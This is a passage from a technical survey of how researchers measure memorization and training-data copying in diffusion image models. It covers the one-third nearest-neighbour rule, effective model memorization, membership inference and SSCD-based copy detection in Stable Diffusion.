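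Another solution is to remove duplicates before searching. Falkiewicz, Lavda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching*, wanted to know whether their model retrieved training images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their model works on a compressed representation of each picture, and they measured distances in that representation. They first removed training images within a distance of 35 of another, then flagged a sample if

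$$1.82\,d_1<d_2$$

This is the same as a ratio below 0.55. They flagged fewer than 0.05% of samples at every setting they tried, but caution that this does not rule out memorization in general.

Removing duplicates until no two remaining images are within 35 of each other ensures that the test flags every sample within about 12.4 of a remaining image. But the model was still trained on the removed images. A copy of one may be as far as 35 from the version that stayed, and at that distance the test flags it only if the second-nearest remaining image is more than 63.7 away. A larger removal distance removes more near-duplicates but makes the test more likely to miss such copies.

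The gap also matters for research that treats the rule's labels as correct. Jaziri and colleagues compare how memorized and other samples behave during denoising and use the differences to detect memorization. If the training set contains duplicates, copies of the duplicated images are labeled as not memorized, and a detector that correctly flagged such a copy would be marked wrong.

Verma and colleagues describe "degenerate attractors", pictures that repeated noising and denoising keeps returning to, although they match no single training image under the rule. Most of them are probably not copies that the rule missed, because they are common early in training and become rarer later, while copying increases with training. Some may be, since a copy of a duplicated training image would also fit the description.

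### Looser and stricter versions

Researchers have used other limits than one third, and some state the limit on a different scale. Gegenfurtner, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference*, compare squared distances:

$$d_1^2\le c\,d_2^2$$

A limit of $c=1/9$ on the ratio of squared distances is equivalent to a limit of 1/3 on the ratio of ordinary distances. Someone who mistakenly used $c=1/3$ with squared distances would accept ordinary ratios up to 0.577 and double the limit for errors at right angles.

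For any limit $r$ on the ratio of ordinary distances, the same derivation shows that a sample passes if it lies within $rD/(1+r)$ of the training image toward the competitor, or within $rD/\sqrt{1-r^2}$ at right angles to that direction. The table compares several versions, using only the closest competitor.

| Rule | Limit on $d_1/d_2$ | Reach towards the competitor | Reach at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
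| Strictest limit in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* | 0.167 | 0.14$D$ | 0.17$D$ |
| One-third rule | 0.333 | 0.25$D$ | 0.35$D$ |
| Falkiewicz and colleagues, after removing duplicates | 0.549 | 0.35$D$ | 0.66$D$ |
| One third applied to squared distances | 0.577 | 0.37$D$ | 0.71$D$ |
| Zhou and colleagues | 0.667 | 0.40$D$ | 0.89$D$ |

The choice can change an experiment's result. Zhou and colleagues compared five models trained on a small set of pictures of cats and caracals, drawing 1,000 samples from each. With a limit of 2/3, they flagged 128 samples from the standard model and 92 from a model whose network does not receive the noise level. They flagged 11, 4 and 4 samples from the other three models, which were trained towards a smoothed version of the optimal solution.

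The lowest ratio reported for each model shows what a stricter rule would have found. It was 0.23 for the standard model and between 0.36 and 0.63 for the other four. Under the one-third rule, all four would have scored zero, and the difference between 92 flagged samples and 4 would have disappeared. But a limit of two-thirds counts samples as copies when they are as little as 1.5 times closer to one training image than to the next, and some of those may not be copies.

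Zhou and colleagues also report average ratios of about 0.94 for the three smoothed models and conclude that their samples usually lie between several training images. A ratio near 1 does not establish this, because a new picture far from the whole training set is also about equally far from its two nearest training images. The same is true of an exact copy of a training image that appears more than once in the set.

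*The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026) trained models on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and took the second nearest image only from the same class. Otherwise the second nearest image to a generated car could be a deer, and the result for cars would depend partly on which deer were in the training set. The restriction can increase $d_2$ but not reduce it, so every sample that would be counted as a copy without the restriction is still counted, and others may be added.

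### Does isolation increase memorization?

The one-third rule is easier to satisfy for isolated training images because the accepted region grows with $D$. This matters for *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, which uses the ratio $d_1/d_2$ to argue that models memorize isolated images more easily.

Suppose a small region around a training image contains a fraction $p$ of all the pictures the data source might produce. In a training set of $P$ images, about $Pp$ will fall in that region. If $p$ is 0.0001, that is 0.1 images on average for a training set of 1,000, and ten for a training set of 100,000. In theory, an image without neighbours dominates the optimal denoiser around it, so the model tends to return to that image. Where there are many neighbours, the model can blend them into something new.

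The paper makes this precise in the limit of a very large number $N$ of values per image. It writes the training-set size as $P=e^{\alpha N}$ and the fraction as $p=e^{\nu N}$, so the expected number of neighbours is

$$Pp=e^{N(\alpha+\nu)}$$

As $N$ grows, this number goes to zero if $\nu<-\alpha$ and to infinity if $\nu>-\alpha$. The theory therefore predicts a sharp boundary between memorized and new regions, and the same model can contain both. This conflicts with the view of Yoon and colleagues that memorization and generalization exclude each other.

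To test the idea, the researchers trained models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and of CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, and drew 4,000 samples from each model. They measured how isolated each training image was by its average squared distance to its ten nearest neighbours. They then assigned every sample to its nearest training image and calculated $\log(d_2/d_1)$, which is large when one training image is much closer than the rest. They also applied the ratio rule with five limits from 1/6 to 2/3.

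Both measures increased with isolation, but the trend weakened as the training set grew. The trend also appeared between groups of images. Models memorized CIFAR-10's trucks and cars, which vary a lot, more than its planes and ships, many of which share a blue background. They also memorized portraits with hats more than portraits without, and a model trained on both CIFAR-10 photographs and handwritten digits memorized the photographs more.

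The rule could produce such a trend even if the model copied every image equally well. Suppose every copy has a random error of 0.05. Near a training image whose closest competitor is 0.1 away, the copy's ratio is

$$\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{0.1^2+0.05^2}}\approx0.45$$

so it does not count under the one-third rule. If the competitor is 0.3 away, the ratio is about 0.16 and the copy counts. The logarithm used in the study has the same bias. Repeating the test with other limits does not help, because the accepted region grows with $D$ at every limit.

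As a control, the researchers repeated the calculation with held-out images in place of the generated samples. For these images, $\log(d_2/d_1)$ stayed almost flat as the nearest training image became more isolated. Isolation alone therefore does not raise the score of unrelated images, so false positives are unlikely to explain the trend.

The control cannot show how the rule treats imperfect copies, because held-out images are not copies. A better test would add the same amount of noise to every training image and check which ones still pass the rule. If the pass rate rose with isolation as steeply as the measured memorization did, we could learn little about the model from the trend. The bias toward isolated images is small when copies are nearly exact, because those pass even in crowded regions, but it is probably larger for models that produce rougher copies.

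Duplicates are probably a smaller problem in this study. The researchers drew their subsets from all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, so the chance that a random subset contains both images of a given duplicate pair is about 1 in 3,600 for a subset of 1,000 and about 1 in 9 for a subset of 20,000. The paper does not mention removing duplicates, so some copies may have gone uncounted in the larger subsets.

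Evidence from methods that do not use the ratio suggests that isolation has an effect. Nasr and colleagues compared membership inference on the most and least isolated CIFAR-10 images, as measured by embeddings. The attack succeeded for 95.6% of the most isolated images and 94.1% of the least isolated. The difference is small but statistically significant, and success rates this high limit how large it could be. However, the attack measures how well images can be identified as training data, not how often the model generates copies of them.

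*From Modes to Memories* uses a more direct experiment, comparing models trained with and without a particular image to measure how much adding the image raises a critical noise level associated with it. This comparison does not depend on a sample passing a nearest-neighbour test. Among 144 images that occurred at most four times, the increase tended to be larger for images further from their nearest neighbour. The rank correlation was moderate, at 0.33, but very unlikely to be due to chance ($p=5\times10^{-5}$).

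In a fit to all 288 added images, the estimated effect of doubling the distance was a factor of 4.25, compared with 1.49 for doubling the number of copies. The 4.25 is an extrapolation, because the distances in the experiment spanned less than one doubling, whereas the number of copies spanned five. Isolation therefore probably increases memorization, but the ratio rule likely exaggerates the effect.

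## Ratios tracked across training-set size and training time

Researchers applying the one-third rule to many training runs have found that models copy more when the training set is smaller or training lasts longer. On CIFAR-10, the memorization ratio has ranged from zero to above 90%. But a model with a measured ratio of zero may still copy at a low rate, and even a model that produces no copies can retain information about most of its training images.

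### From 50,000 training images to 1,000

Gu and colleagues first trained EDM, a widely used diffusion model, without labels on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They turned off data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly altering training images, to make clear which images counted as originals. Throughout training, none of 10,000 generated samples counted as a copy under the one-third rule.

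They then trained the same model on random subsets. After 4,000 epochs, or passes through the training set, the ratio was still close to zero with 20,000 or 10,000 images, but copies appeared with 5,000 and 2,000. For their main experiments, they trained a somewhat smaller network for 40,000 epochs. The table gives each model's highest ratio during training.

| Training images | No labels | True class labels | A unique label for each image |
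|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.1% | 96.6% | 100.0% |
| 2,000 | 60.9% | 79.5% | 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 34.6% | 55.6% | 99.9% |
| 4,000 | 17.1% | 37.6% | 99.6% |
| 5,000 | 9.0% | 23.0% | 99.7% |

Chance explains little of these differences. When the researchers repeated two similar experiments with three random seeds each, the ratio typically varied by less than 0.2 percentage points.

The ratio of zero for the full training set is harder to compare with the table because the longest run on all 50,000 images lasted 12,000 epochs. That model was trained on each image less than a third as often as the models in the table.

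### Effective model memorization

To compare models, Gu and colleagues look for the largest training set that a model still copies almost all the time. They call its size the effective model memorization, or EMM:

$$\mathrm{EMM}_\zeta(P,M,T)=\max\left\{N:\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(D,M,T)\right]\ge 1-\zeta,\ D\sim P,\ |D|=N\right\}$$

Here $P$ is the source of the data, $M$ the design of the model, $T$ the training procedure, and $R$ the memorization ratio after training on a set $D$ of $N$ images. The researchers set $\zeta=0.1$, so the cut-off is 90%.

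Finding the exact EMM would require training models at every training-set size, so the paper interpolates between a size with a ratio above 90% and the next size tested, where the ratio is below 90%. For the models without labels in the table, linear interpolation between 1,000 and 2,000 images gives an EMM of about 1,070. A 50% cut-off would give about 2,400. The paper acknowledges that there is no principled way to choose the cut-off, but reports that other choices led to the same conclusions about what raises or lowers the EMM. Models trained on more images than the EMM can still copy, and at 5,000 images 9% of samples were copies.

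The method assumes that adding images from the same source never raises the memorization ratio. Otherwise the ratio could fall below 90% and rise above it again at a larger size, and the interpolation would miss the true maximum. The one-third rule helps this assumption hold, because a copy of fixed quality is less likely to satisfy the rule when the training set is larger.

A check with a second metric suggests that this bias does not explain the main result. Gu and colleagues also measured the average pixel distance from a sample to its nearest training image, which doesn't depend on a threshold or a second-nearest image. When the training set grew from 1,000 to 2,000 images, this average rose from 6.35 to 14.77, while the ratio fell from 92% to 61%. If the model kept generating the same kind of samples, a larger training set should lower the distance, because it offers more chances of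 a close match. The distance rose instead, so the samples had moved away from the training images.

The other factors in the study also had the same effects on both metrics. But an average distance is of little use for finding rare copies, because if 0.1% of samples were exact copies, the average would fall by only about 0.1%.

### Resolution, width and labels

Smaller images are much easier to memorize. With the same network, the EMM was about 1,000 for CIFAR-10 images at their normal 32 × 32 pixels, slightly over 4,000 at 16 × 16, and about 8,000 at 8 × 8. On FFHQ, a portrait dataset, it was between 500 and 1,000 at 64 × 64 pixels and close to 4,000 at 32 × 32. An EMM measured on thumbnails is therefore a poor guide to how much a model would memorize from full-sized photographs.

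Wider networks, which have more channels in each layer, memorized more. Increasing the width setting from 128 to 320 raised the EMM about fourfold, to roughly 5,000. As depth increased, the EMM rose up to six blocks per resolution and then fell. The number of parameters alone does not predict how much a model copies. The widest network had about 219 million parameters, while one with 12 blocks had about 138 million but an EMM of only between 1,000 and 2,000.

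Labels increased copying even when they did not describe the images. Ten random labels increased it about as much as the ten true class names. With 5,000 training images, the ratio was about 10% when all images shared one label and over 90% when each image was randomly assigned one of 1,000 labels. Each of the 1,000 labels covered only about five images, so training was something like using many very small training sets.

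The ratio above 65% on the full training set comes from giving each of the 50,000 images its own label. Gu and colleagues had first suggested that EDM lacked the capacity to memorize so many images, but this result is evidence against that explanation. The layer that processes the labels adds some capacity, but the network was otherwise similar and trained on the same images for no more epochs, and its output changed from no detected copies to mostly copies.

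### When copying begins

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured how long a model can train before it starts to copy. They trained networks with 4 million parameters on sets of 128 to 32,768 celebrity portraits, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels in grayscale. At intervals during training, they drew 10,000 samples and applied the one-third rule.

Good pictures appeared after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copying began later, at a time proportional to the number $n$ of training images:

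$$\tau_{\text{mem}}\approx 300\,n$$

Copying becomes detectable after about 307,000 training steps with 1,024 images, and after almost 10 million with 32,768. Stopping training after the pictures become good but before this point gives a model that makes good pictures without detectable copying. On these figures, with about 330 training images, copies appear as soon as the pictures are good. Changing the limit in the rule from one third to one quarter or one half did not affect the proportionality between training-set size and the time at which copying appears.

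Less frequent repetition of each image does not seem to explain the delay. Each training step used at most 512 images, so doubling a large training set halved how often each image came up. But when Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, so that each image came up equally often at every size, the starting time was still proportional to $n$. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) also finds that the starting time does not depend on how many images each step uses.

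The explanation that Bonnaire and colleagues favour is that networks learn smooth functions before irregular ones. The optimal denoiser changes abruptly between neighbouring training images, and these irregular details are what make it copy. To study this mathematically, they analysed a simple network with $p$ hidden units, of which only the last layer learns. Training removes the error in each direction at a rate proportional to a number $\lambda$, so the remaining error shrinks as $e^{-c\lambda\tau}$, where $c$ is a constant. For directions that reflect the data source in general, $\lambda$ is on the scale of $p/d$, where $d$ is the number of values in an image. For directions that reflect the particular training set, it is on the scale of $p/n$. The ratio of the two learning times is therefore

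$$\frac{\tau_{\text{mem}}}{\tau_{\text{gen}}}\sim\frac{p/d}{p/n}=\frac{n}{d}$$

where $\tau_{\text{gen}}$ is the time at which good pictures appear. This holds when $p$ is much larger than $n$ and $n$ is much larger than $d$. If the training set is too large for the network to fit, the model does not memorize it however long training lasts.

The factor of 300 is specific to these experiments. In the portrait models, doubling the network's width halved both times. Gu and colleagues trained for 40,000 epochs with 512 images per step, which is only 78 steps per training image, yet their models trained on 1,000 images already copied heavily. They used Adam, which Bonnaire and colleagues found needs far fewer steps than the training algorithm in their own main experiments.

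In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) found that the start of memorization in much larger networks was delayed roughly in proportion to training-set size. They trained models with about half a billion parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images and applied the one-third rule to 32,768 samples at each checkpoint. They took memorization to start when the errors on training and held-out images diverged. By the end of training, the share of copies ranged from 1% with the largest set to 100% with the smaller ones. When they stopped training on the 16,384-image set early, the model produced good pictures and they found no copies.

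These percentages depend on whether the researchers gave each model the same number of steps or the same number of epochs. Favero and colleagues trained every model for 262,144 steps, which is 128 steps per image for the smallest set and 16 for the largest. Much of the difference between 100% and 1% could therefore come from copying starting later on larger sets. Gu and colleagues trained every model for the same number of epochs. If the time at which copying starts is proportional to the size of the set, all their models trained for the same multiple of that time, and a later start cannot explain the fall from 92% to 9%. Larger training sets apparently reduce copying as well as delay it.

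Marion and Wu also found that copying started later and then increased more slowly with larger training sets in their CIFAR-10 experiments. They counted a sample as a copy if its SSCD similarity to a training image exceeded 0.6. This test does not use the second-nearest image, so the pattern does not depend on the one-third rule.

Favero and colleagues also trained a text model with about 165 million parameters on 64 to 1,024 passages from Wikipedia, each 256 characters long. The model starts with hidden characters and fills them in. For each of 1,024 generated passages, they found the closest training passage and calculated the share of positions where the characters matched. The training time at which memorization began was again proportional to the size of the training set. The average share is not a memorization ratio, however, because unrelated passages also match at some positions by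 chance.

Another of their experiments tested whether samples depend on the training set before copying begins. They trained two models on sets of 2,048 celebrity portraits with no images in common, then generated pictures from both using the same random noise. Early in training, the two models produced almost identical pictures. Later their outputs diverged, and each became more similar to its own training set. The early similarity is better evidence of generalization than a count of zero copies, because it does not depend on a threshold for what counts as a copy.

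The starting time applies to a training set as a whole, but particular images can be copied much sooner. Stable Diffusion reproduced heavily duplicated images despite being trained on 160 million images. Bonnaire and colleagues acknowledge such partial memorization, though they expect models trained on large and varied datasets to avoid the general copying they studied.

### What a zero leaves open

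Suppose the true memorization ratio is $p$. The chance that 10,000 independent samples contain no copies is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of $p$ for which this chance is 5%:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/10{,}000}\approx 0.0003=0.03\%$$

At a rate of 0.03%, a model would produce about 300 copies in a million samples. If no copies are found, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about three divided by the number of samples, so ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million samples.

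The limit applies to all training images together, so it barely constrains how many of them the model can reproduce. If a total rate of 0.01% were spread evenly over 50,000 images, a copy of each would appear about once in 500 million samples. Even though the model could reproduce every training image, a set of 10,000 samples would contain no copies 37% of the time.

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues found 1,280 distinct training images in about a million CIFAR-10 samples, or at least 12 copies per 10,000 samples. Gu and colleagues found none in 10,000 samples. Their smaller sample is very unlikely to explain the difference, because at Carlini and Nasr's rate the chance of seeing no copies in 10,000 samples is only about 1 in 200,000.

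The difference must come mainly from the experiments themselves. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues used the looser adaptive distance and combined results from 16 models, each trained on a random half of the dataset. Gu and colleagues applied the one-third rule to one model trained on the full set. The two studies also used different networks and training procedures. The results are compatible, but they do not show what a million samples from Gu and colleagues' model would have contained.

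Another result from Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, which Gu and colleagues cite, is closer to the limit. Two standard diffusion models yielded 200 to 300 distinct training images from about a million samples. If each appeared only once, the ratio would be 0.02% to 0.03%. A test with 10,000 samples would then find two or three copies on average, but 6% to 15% of such tests would find none.

The calculation accounts only for chance in sampling. Drawing more samples does not help with copies that the rule cannot count, such as those of exactly duplicated training images. A model that has learned badly can also produce a ratio of zero. With strong weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, Gu and colleagues reduced the ratio on 2,000 images from 61% to 0.03%, but the Fréchet inception distance rose from 14 to 52, which indicates much worse pictures. Part of that rise probably reflects the loss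 of the copies, since Gu and colleagues measured the distance against the training images.

### Information that samples do not show

Membership inference tests whether a given image was in the training set. It can detect traces of training images without generating any copies. The tester adds noise to the image and measures the model's error in removing it. This error tends to be lower for training images.

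The error also depends on how hard the picture is to denoise, so one threshold for all images works poorly. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues therefore used 16 models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10. For each image $x$, they compared the errors of models that had trained on it with the errors of models that had not, and fitted a normal distribution to each group. For a new model with error $\ell$, they calculated

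$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{p(\ell\mid\text{trained on }x)}{p(\ell\mid\text{not trained on }x)}$$

A high value suggests that $x$ was in the new model's training set. At a 1% false-positive rate, this test correctly identifies about 70% of the training images. For a model trained on 25,000 of the 50,000 images, that means about 17,500 correct identifications and 250 false ones. At a stricter false-positive rate of 0.1%, averaging the error over several noise patterns and mirrored versions of the image raised the share correctly identified from 7% to 44%.

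The 70% comes from membership tests on models with class labels, while the 2.5% is the share of CIFAR-10 that the same researchers extracted from models without them. The two figures also measure different abilities. A membership test needs only a small but reliable difference in error to identify a training image, and its success does not show that the model could produce the image for someone who did not already have it.

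*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes a related signal for deciding when to stop training, without generating thousands of samples at each checkpoint. The method measures how sharply the error changes around training images and around held-out images, and training stops when the two measurements differ by more than a chosen amount.

Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Diffusion Models Generalize but Not in the Way You Might Think*, offer an explanation of how a model can memorize without this showing in its samples. They added noise of strength $\sigma$ to training and held-out images, had the model reconstruct each image in one step, and compared the average squared errors:

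$$G(\sigma)=\frac{E_{\text{held-out}}(\sigma)-E_{\text{training}}(\sigma)}{E_{\text{training}}(\sigma)}$$

The gap is the error on held-out images minus the error on training images, divided by the error on training images. If the errors are 15 on held-out images and 10 on training images, the gap is 0.5. In models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the gap grew with longer training and larger networks. After enough training, error on held-out images rose while error on training images kept falling.

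The gap was largest at intermediate noise levels, where information about the particular training images helps the model most. Under heavy noise, the model can only predict a blend of many images, and under light noise the original is still visible. Membership inference also worked best at intermediate noise levels.

Kaiser and Kollmann then used a Fréchet distance to compare the overall statistics of images generated from pure noise with those of training and held-out images. The gap levelled off or shrank with longer training. It also stayed small when they ran the normal generation process to an intermediate noise level and finished with a single reconstruction step. They conclude that generation reaches the same noise levels as training but rarely passes through the images on which the network has overfitted, which are real images with random noise added.

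The comparison of statistics is weak evidence that the samples contain no copies. For ImageNet, the researchers compared 50,000 samples with random sets of 50,000 training images, each about 4% of the training set. A model that returned random training images would also show almost no gap, because its samples would have nearly the same statistics as either training or held-out images. The result suggests that the overfitting does not distort the samples as a whole, but only a direct search could show how many are copies.

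Verma and colleagues repeatedly added noise to images and removed it, and recovered training images from models trained on CelebA and CIFAR-10 whose ordinary samples contained no copies. Each cycle adds noise to a finished image, much as training does, which may help the method reach memorized images that generation from pure noise rarely produces. The researchers also found that the models' behavior differed between training and held-out images before the first copy appeared. The training time before this difference emerged grew in proportion to the number of training images, as did the time before copying began.

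## Stable Diffusion searched with copy-detection features

Pixel rules count a sample only if the whole picture nearly matches a training image, so they miss a copied sofa in a new room. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) tried to count copied objects too by comparing embeddings instead of pixels. They found that 1.88% of their samples from Stable Diffusion 1.4 had similarity scores above 0.5 against a small part of its training data. The 0.5 threshold later became a standard rule, although the team had used it to choose samples to display and had not measured its error rate.

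### Counting objects

Under their definition, a sample contains replicated content if an object in its foreground or background appears identically in a training image, ignoring small differences like those from data augmentation, such as flips or colour changes. The team chose objects because copyright disputes are likely to concern them. They left out style, which they considered too subjective, and copying it usually does not count as infringement.

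The definition is informal and sets no distance or threshold. The paper leaves the reader to judge how similar a copy must be. To count copies, the team still needed a detector.

### Whole-image and split-product scores

The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings is their inner product, the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. If both embeddings are scaled to length 1, the inner product is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common.

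Somepalli and colleagues saw a problem with this score for samples that combine several sources. Suppose a sample contains a car from one training image and a tree from another. A good detector should place the sample close to both images. But then, by the triangle inequality, the two images must also be close to each other, even though they share nothing.

How much this matters depends on the threshold. If the two training images have a similarity of 0, the sample's similarities $s_1$ and $s_2$ to them must satisfy

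$$s_1^2+s_2^2\le 1$$

A sample can have a similarity of 0.7 to each of two unrelated images, but not 0.75 to both. At a threshold of 0.5, a sample could match four unrelated images at once. These limits come from geometry alone, and a real network may not score collages that highly.

The team's alternative, the split-product score, cuts each embedding into chunks, compares corresponding chunks, and keeps the highest result:

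$$s_{\text{split}}(a,b)=\max_j\ \langle a^{(j)},b^{(j)}\rangle$$

The car can now match in one chunk and the tree in another, even if the two training images don't match each other. The team used this score with DINO, a network that computes a separate list of numbers for each small patch of an image. They found that this score matched images more by meaning, while the ordinary inner product required closer pixel similarity.

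### Ten networks on ten datasets

No labelled collection of copied objects existed, so the team built five test sets. For two, they cut an object or a background out of a photograph, altered it, and pasted it into another photograph. For a third, they pasted in random square patches. For the remaining two, they kept a small patch or a diagonal half of an image and had a diffusion model fill in the rest. They added five existing datasets for image retrieval, the task of finding related pictures in a collection.

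The team tested ten networks by mean average precision. For each query image, a network ranks the other images by similarity and scores 100 if all the correct matches come first. The table shows the three networks the team kept.

| Test set | Correct match | SSCD | DINO with split-product | Swin Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | Same building | 30.2 | 32.1 | 40.1 |
| Paris | Same building | 45.8 | 45.4 | 72.1 |
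| CUB-200 | Same kind of bird | 2.0 | 5.8 | 15.5 |
| GPR1200 | Same class | 31.4 | 29.4 | 54.1 |
| INSTRE | Same object in another setting | 53.5 | 50.1 | 68.5 |
| Pasted objects and backgrounds, COCO | Source image | 67.0 | 46.4 | 24.5 |
| Pasted objects and backgrounds, VOC | Source image | 65.8 | 45.3 | 24.3 |
| Pasted squares | Source image | 89.8 | 93.5 | 74.8 |
| Diagonal half kept | Source image | 99.9 | 98.9 | 40.7 |
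| Small patch kept | Source image | 96.1 | 95.9 | 14.8 |

By average rank over all ten datasets, DINO and Swin tied at 4.1, just ahead of SSCD at 4.2. But some of the matches that improve a network's rank would be errors in a count of copies. On the Oxford data, a network scores well by matching separate photographs of the same building, which are not copies of each other. SSCD scored lowest of the ten networks on the bird photographs. This worsened its average rank, but a low score there is close to what a copy detector should get.

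SSCD ranked first on four of the five datasets with real copying and second on the other. Its scores of 66 and 67 for pasted objects and backgrounds are the most relevant to the definition, and they are low enough that SSCD could miss many copies.

### How SSCD works

Pizzi, Roy and colleagues introduced SSCD in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (2022). They built it at Meta for content moderation, to recognize new uploads of a picture that a moderator had already judged. They define copies as images that come from the same two-dimensional source, so two photographs of one scene are not copies.

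The network learns without labels. For each batch of 4,096 images, the software makes two altered versions of every image by cropping, flipping, blurring or recolouring it. In the stronger versions of the training, it may also rotate the image, compress it, or add text and emoji. The network turns each version into 512 numbers, scaled to length 1. If $s_{ij}$ is the inner product for versions $i$ and $j$ of the same image, the error to reduce is

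$$\ell_{ij}=-\log\frac{\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}$$

with $\tau=0.05$. The error is small when the two versions are much more similar to each other than to anything else in the batch. Some training images blend two pictures or paste part of one into another, and the network has to match them to both sources.

A second term pushes different images apart. For $N$ images with embeddings $z_i$, it is

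$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\left(\min_{j}\|z_i-z_j\|\right)$$

where $j$ runs only over versions of other images. The logarithm makes the push strongest for images that are almost on top of each other. This spreads the embeddings more evenly, so that a given similarity means about the same thing for different kinds of pictures. On a benchmark with one threshold for all queries, the term raised average precision from 33.0 to 50.4.

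Pizzi and colleagues improved the results further by subtracting a query's average similarity to its nearest neighbours in a background collection from its similarity scores. This raised average precision from 61.5 to 72.5 for their best standard-size model. Much like the adaptive distance on CIFAR-10, the correction lowers the scores of plain pictures that resemble many others. Somepalli and colleagues used the uncorrected similarity.

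According to the documentation for the *sscd copy detection* code, pairs scoring above 0.75 are copies with 90% precision, so 10% of the matches are wrong. That figure applies to one version of the network on its benchmark. Somepalli and colleagues used a lower threshold and a version trained on ImageNet. Precision also falls when copies are rarer, because the same number of chance matches then makes up a larger share of all matches.

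Pizzi and colleagues designed SSCD to produce a shortlist, and they note that high precision often requires a further check. They also warn that it tends to ignore text, may match different photographs of the same landmark, and can miss a copy that fills only a small part of a picture. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large image dataset, reports a false match in which two bar charts with the same layout but different data and titles had an SSCD similarity of 0.92.

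### About 170 samples above 0.5

For Stable Diffusion, the team judged DINO with the split-product score slightly better at finding copies, but chose SSCD because it was much faster. SSCD represents each image as one list of 512 numbers. At the usual input size of 224 × 224 pixels, this version of DINO produces 196 lists of 768 numbers, one per patch, which is nearly 300 times as many numbers per image as SSCD.

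The researchers drew 9,000 captions at random from a set of 12 million training images, generated one sample per caption, and compared each sample with all 12 million images. About 170 samples had a similarity above 0.5 to the most similar training image, which gives a memorization ratio of 1.88%. With 9,000 samples, the margin of sampling error is about 0.3 percentage points.

The team used the 0.5 threshold to select the pictures shown in the paper's figures. They saw a lot of copying among the 170 samples above it, but did not report how many of those contained a copied object or how many copies scored below the threshold. The 1.88% is therefore the share of samples that scored above 0.5, and the share that contained copies could be higher or lower.

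The first paper uses 0.5 as a threshold for display. A follow-up by the same team, *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2023), makes it a rule, describing samples above 0.5 as likely copies of at least an object. The first paper also treats training images as duplicates above 0.95, while the follow-up uses 0.7 for nearly identical training images and 0.4 as a sign of pixel-level copying in samples.

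### Prompts and the images they lead to

None of the samples matched the image whose caption served as the prompt. In one pair shown in the appendix, the prompt is the same as the matching image's caption, a headline about the video game *The Long Dark*. Both can be true only if more than one training image has that caption.

A search that compared each sample only with the training image whose caption was used as the prompt would therefore have found no copies. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues recovered images from their own captions, but they started with the most duplicated images in the training set. Random captions seem to produce copies differently, by containing phrases that the model associates with some other picture. When a prompt included "Canvas Wall Art Print", about 20% of the samples showed a particular sofa from the training data. Prompts about Hokusai's *Great Wave* still produced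 the shape of his wave after the team removed every word except "painting" and "wave".

Somepalli and colleagues also checked whether the copied images were duplicated in the training data. A random training image appeared 11.6 times on average, and the nearest neighbour of a random sample only 3.1 times. For neighbours with a similarity above 0.5, the average was 34.1. This is consistent with the results of Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, but the evidence is limited. At a rate of 1.88%, only about 19 of the 1,000 samples in the comparison would pass the threshold, so a few heavily duplicated pictures could account for the high average.

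### Searching part of the training data

The 12 million images searched came from a subset filtered for image quality. According to the paper, the model had trained on more than 2 billion images, so the search covered less than 0.6% of them. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues put the training set at 160 million images, which would raise the share to 7.5%. One sample reproduced Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, which was not among the 12 million images but was among the 600 million used for later training.

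Dividing 1.88% by 0.6% would not correct for searching only part of the training data, and would give a ratio above 300%. The captions came from the same 12 million images that were searched, so the training pictures they lead the model to copy are probably more common there than elsewhere. Duplication also complicates any correction. A random 0.6% of the training data would have a 45% chance of including at least one of 100 copies of a picture, but a quality filter is likely to keep or reject identical copies together.

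The follow-up searched far more images and used more realistic prompts. The team generated images with Stable Diffusion 2.1 from 100,000 prompts that people had typed, then searched about 400 million training images, roughly 40% of the total. About 1,200 of the generated images (1.2%) scored above 0.5.

The drop from 1.88% to 1.2% does not show that version 2.1 copies less, because the prompts and the number of images searched also changed. Version 2.1's developers had removed duplicates from the training data, which should reduce copying. The larger search pushes the measured rate up, because it finds more real copies and, at the same threshold, more false matches. Suppose an unrelated training image has a 1 in 10 billion chance of scoring above 0.5 against a given sample. If these chances are independent, a search of 12 million images wrongly flags 0.12% of samples, and a search of 400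 million wrongly flags 3.9%.

The follow-up shows some of the false matches. Many involve simple textures or a shared style, and some involve cartoons, perhaps because SSCD was trained mostly on photographs. The team still expects 1.2% to be an underestimate, because the search probably missed other copies. They give no figures for false matches or missed copies, so 1.2% could be too high or too low.

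### Training images as a baseline

A high similarity means less if the training images themselves are very similar. In their first paper, Somepalli and colleagues therefore compared two sets of scores. For each sample $g$, they found the similarity to its nearest neighbour in the training set $D$. For randomly chosen training images $x$, they found the similarity to the nearest other training image:

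$$\max_{y\in D}s(g,y)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_{y\in D,\ y\ne x}s(x,y)$$

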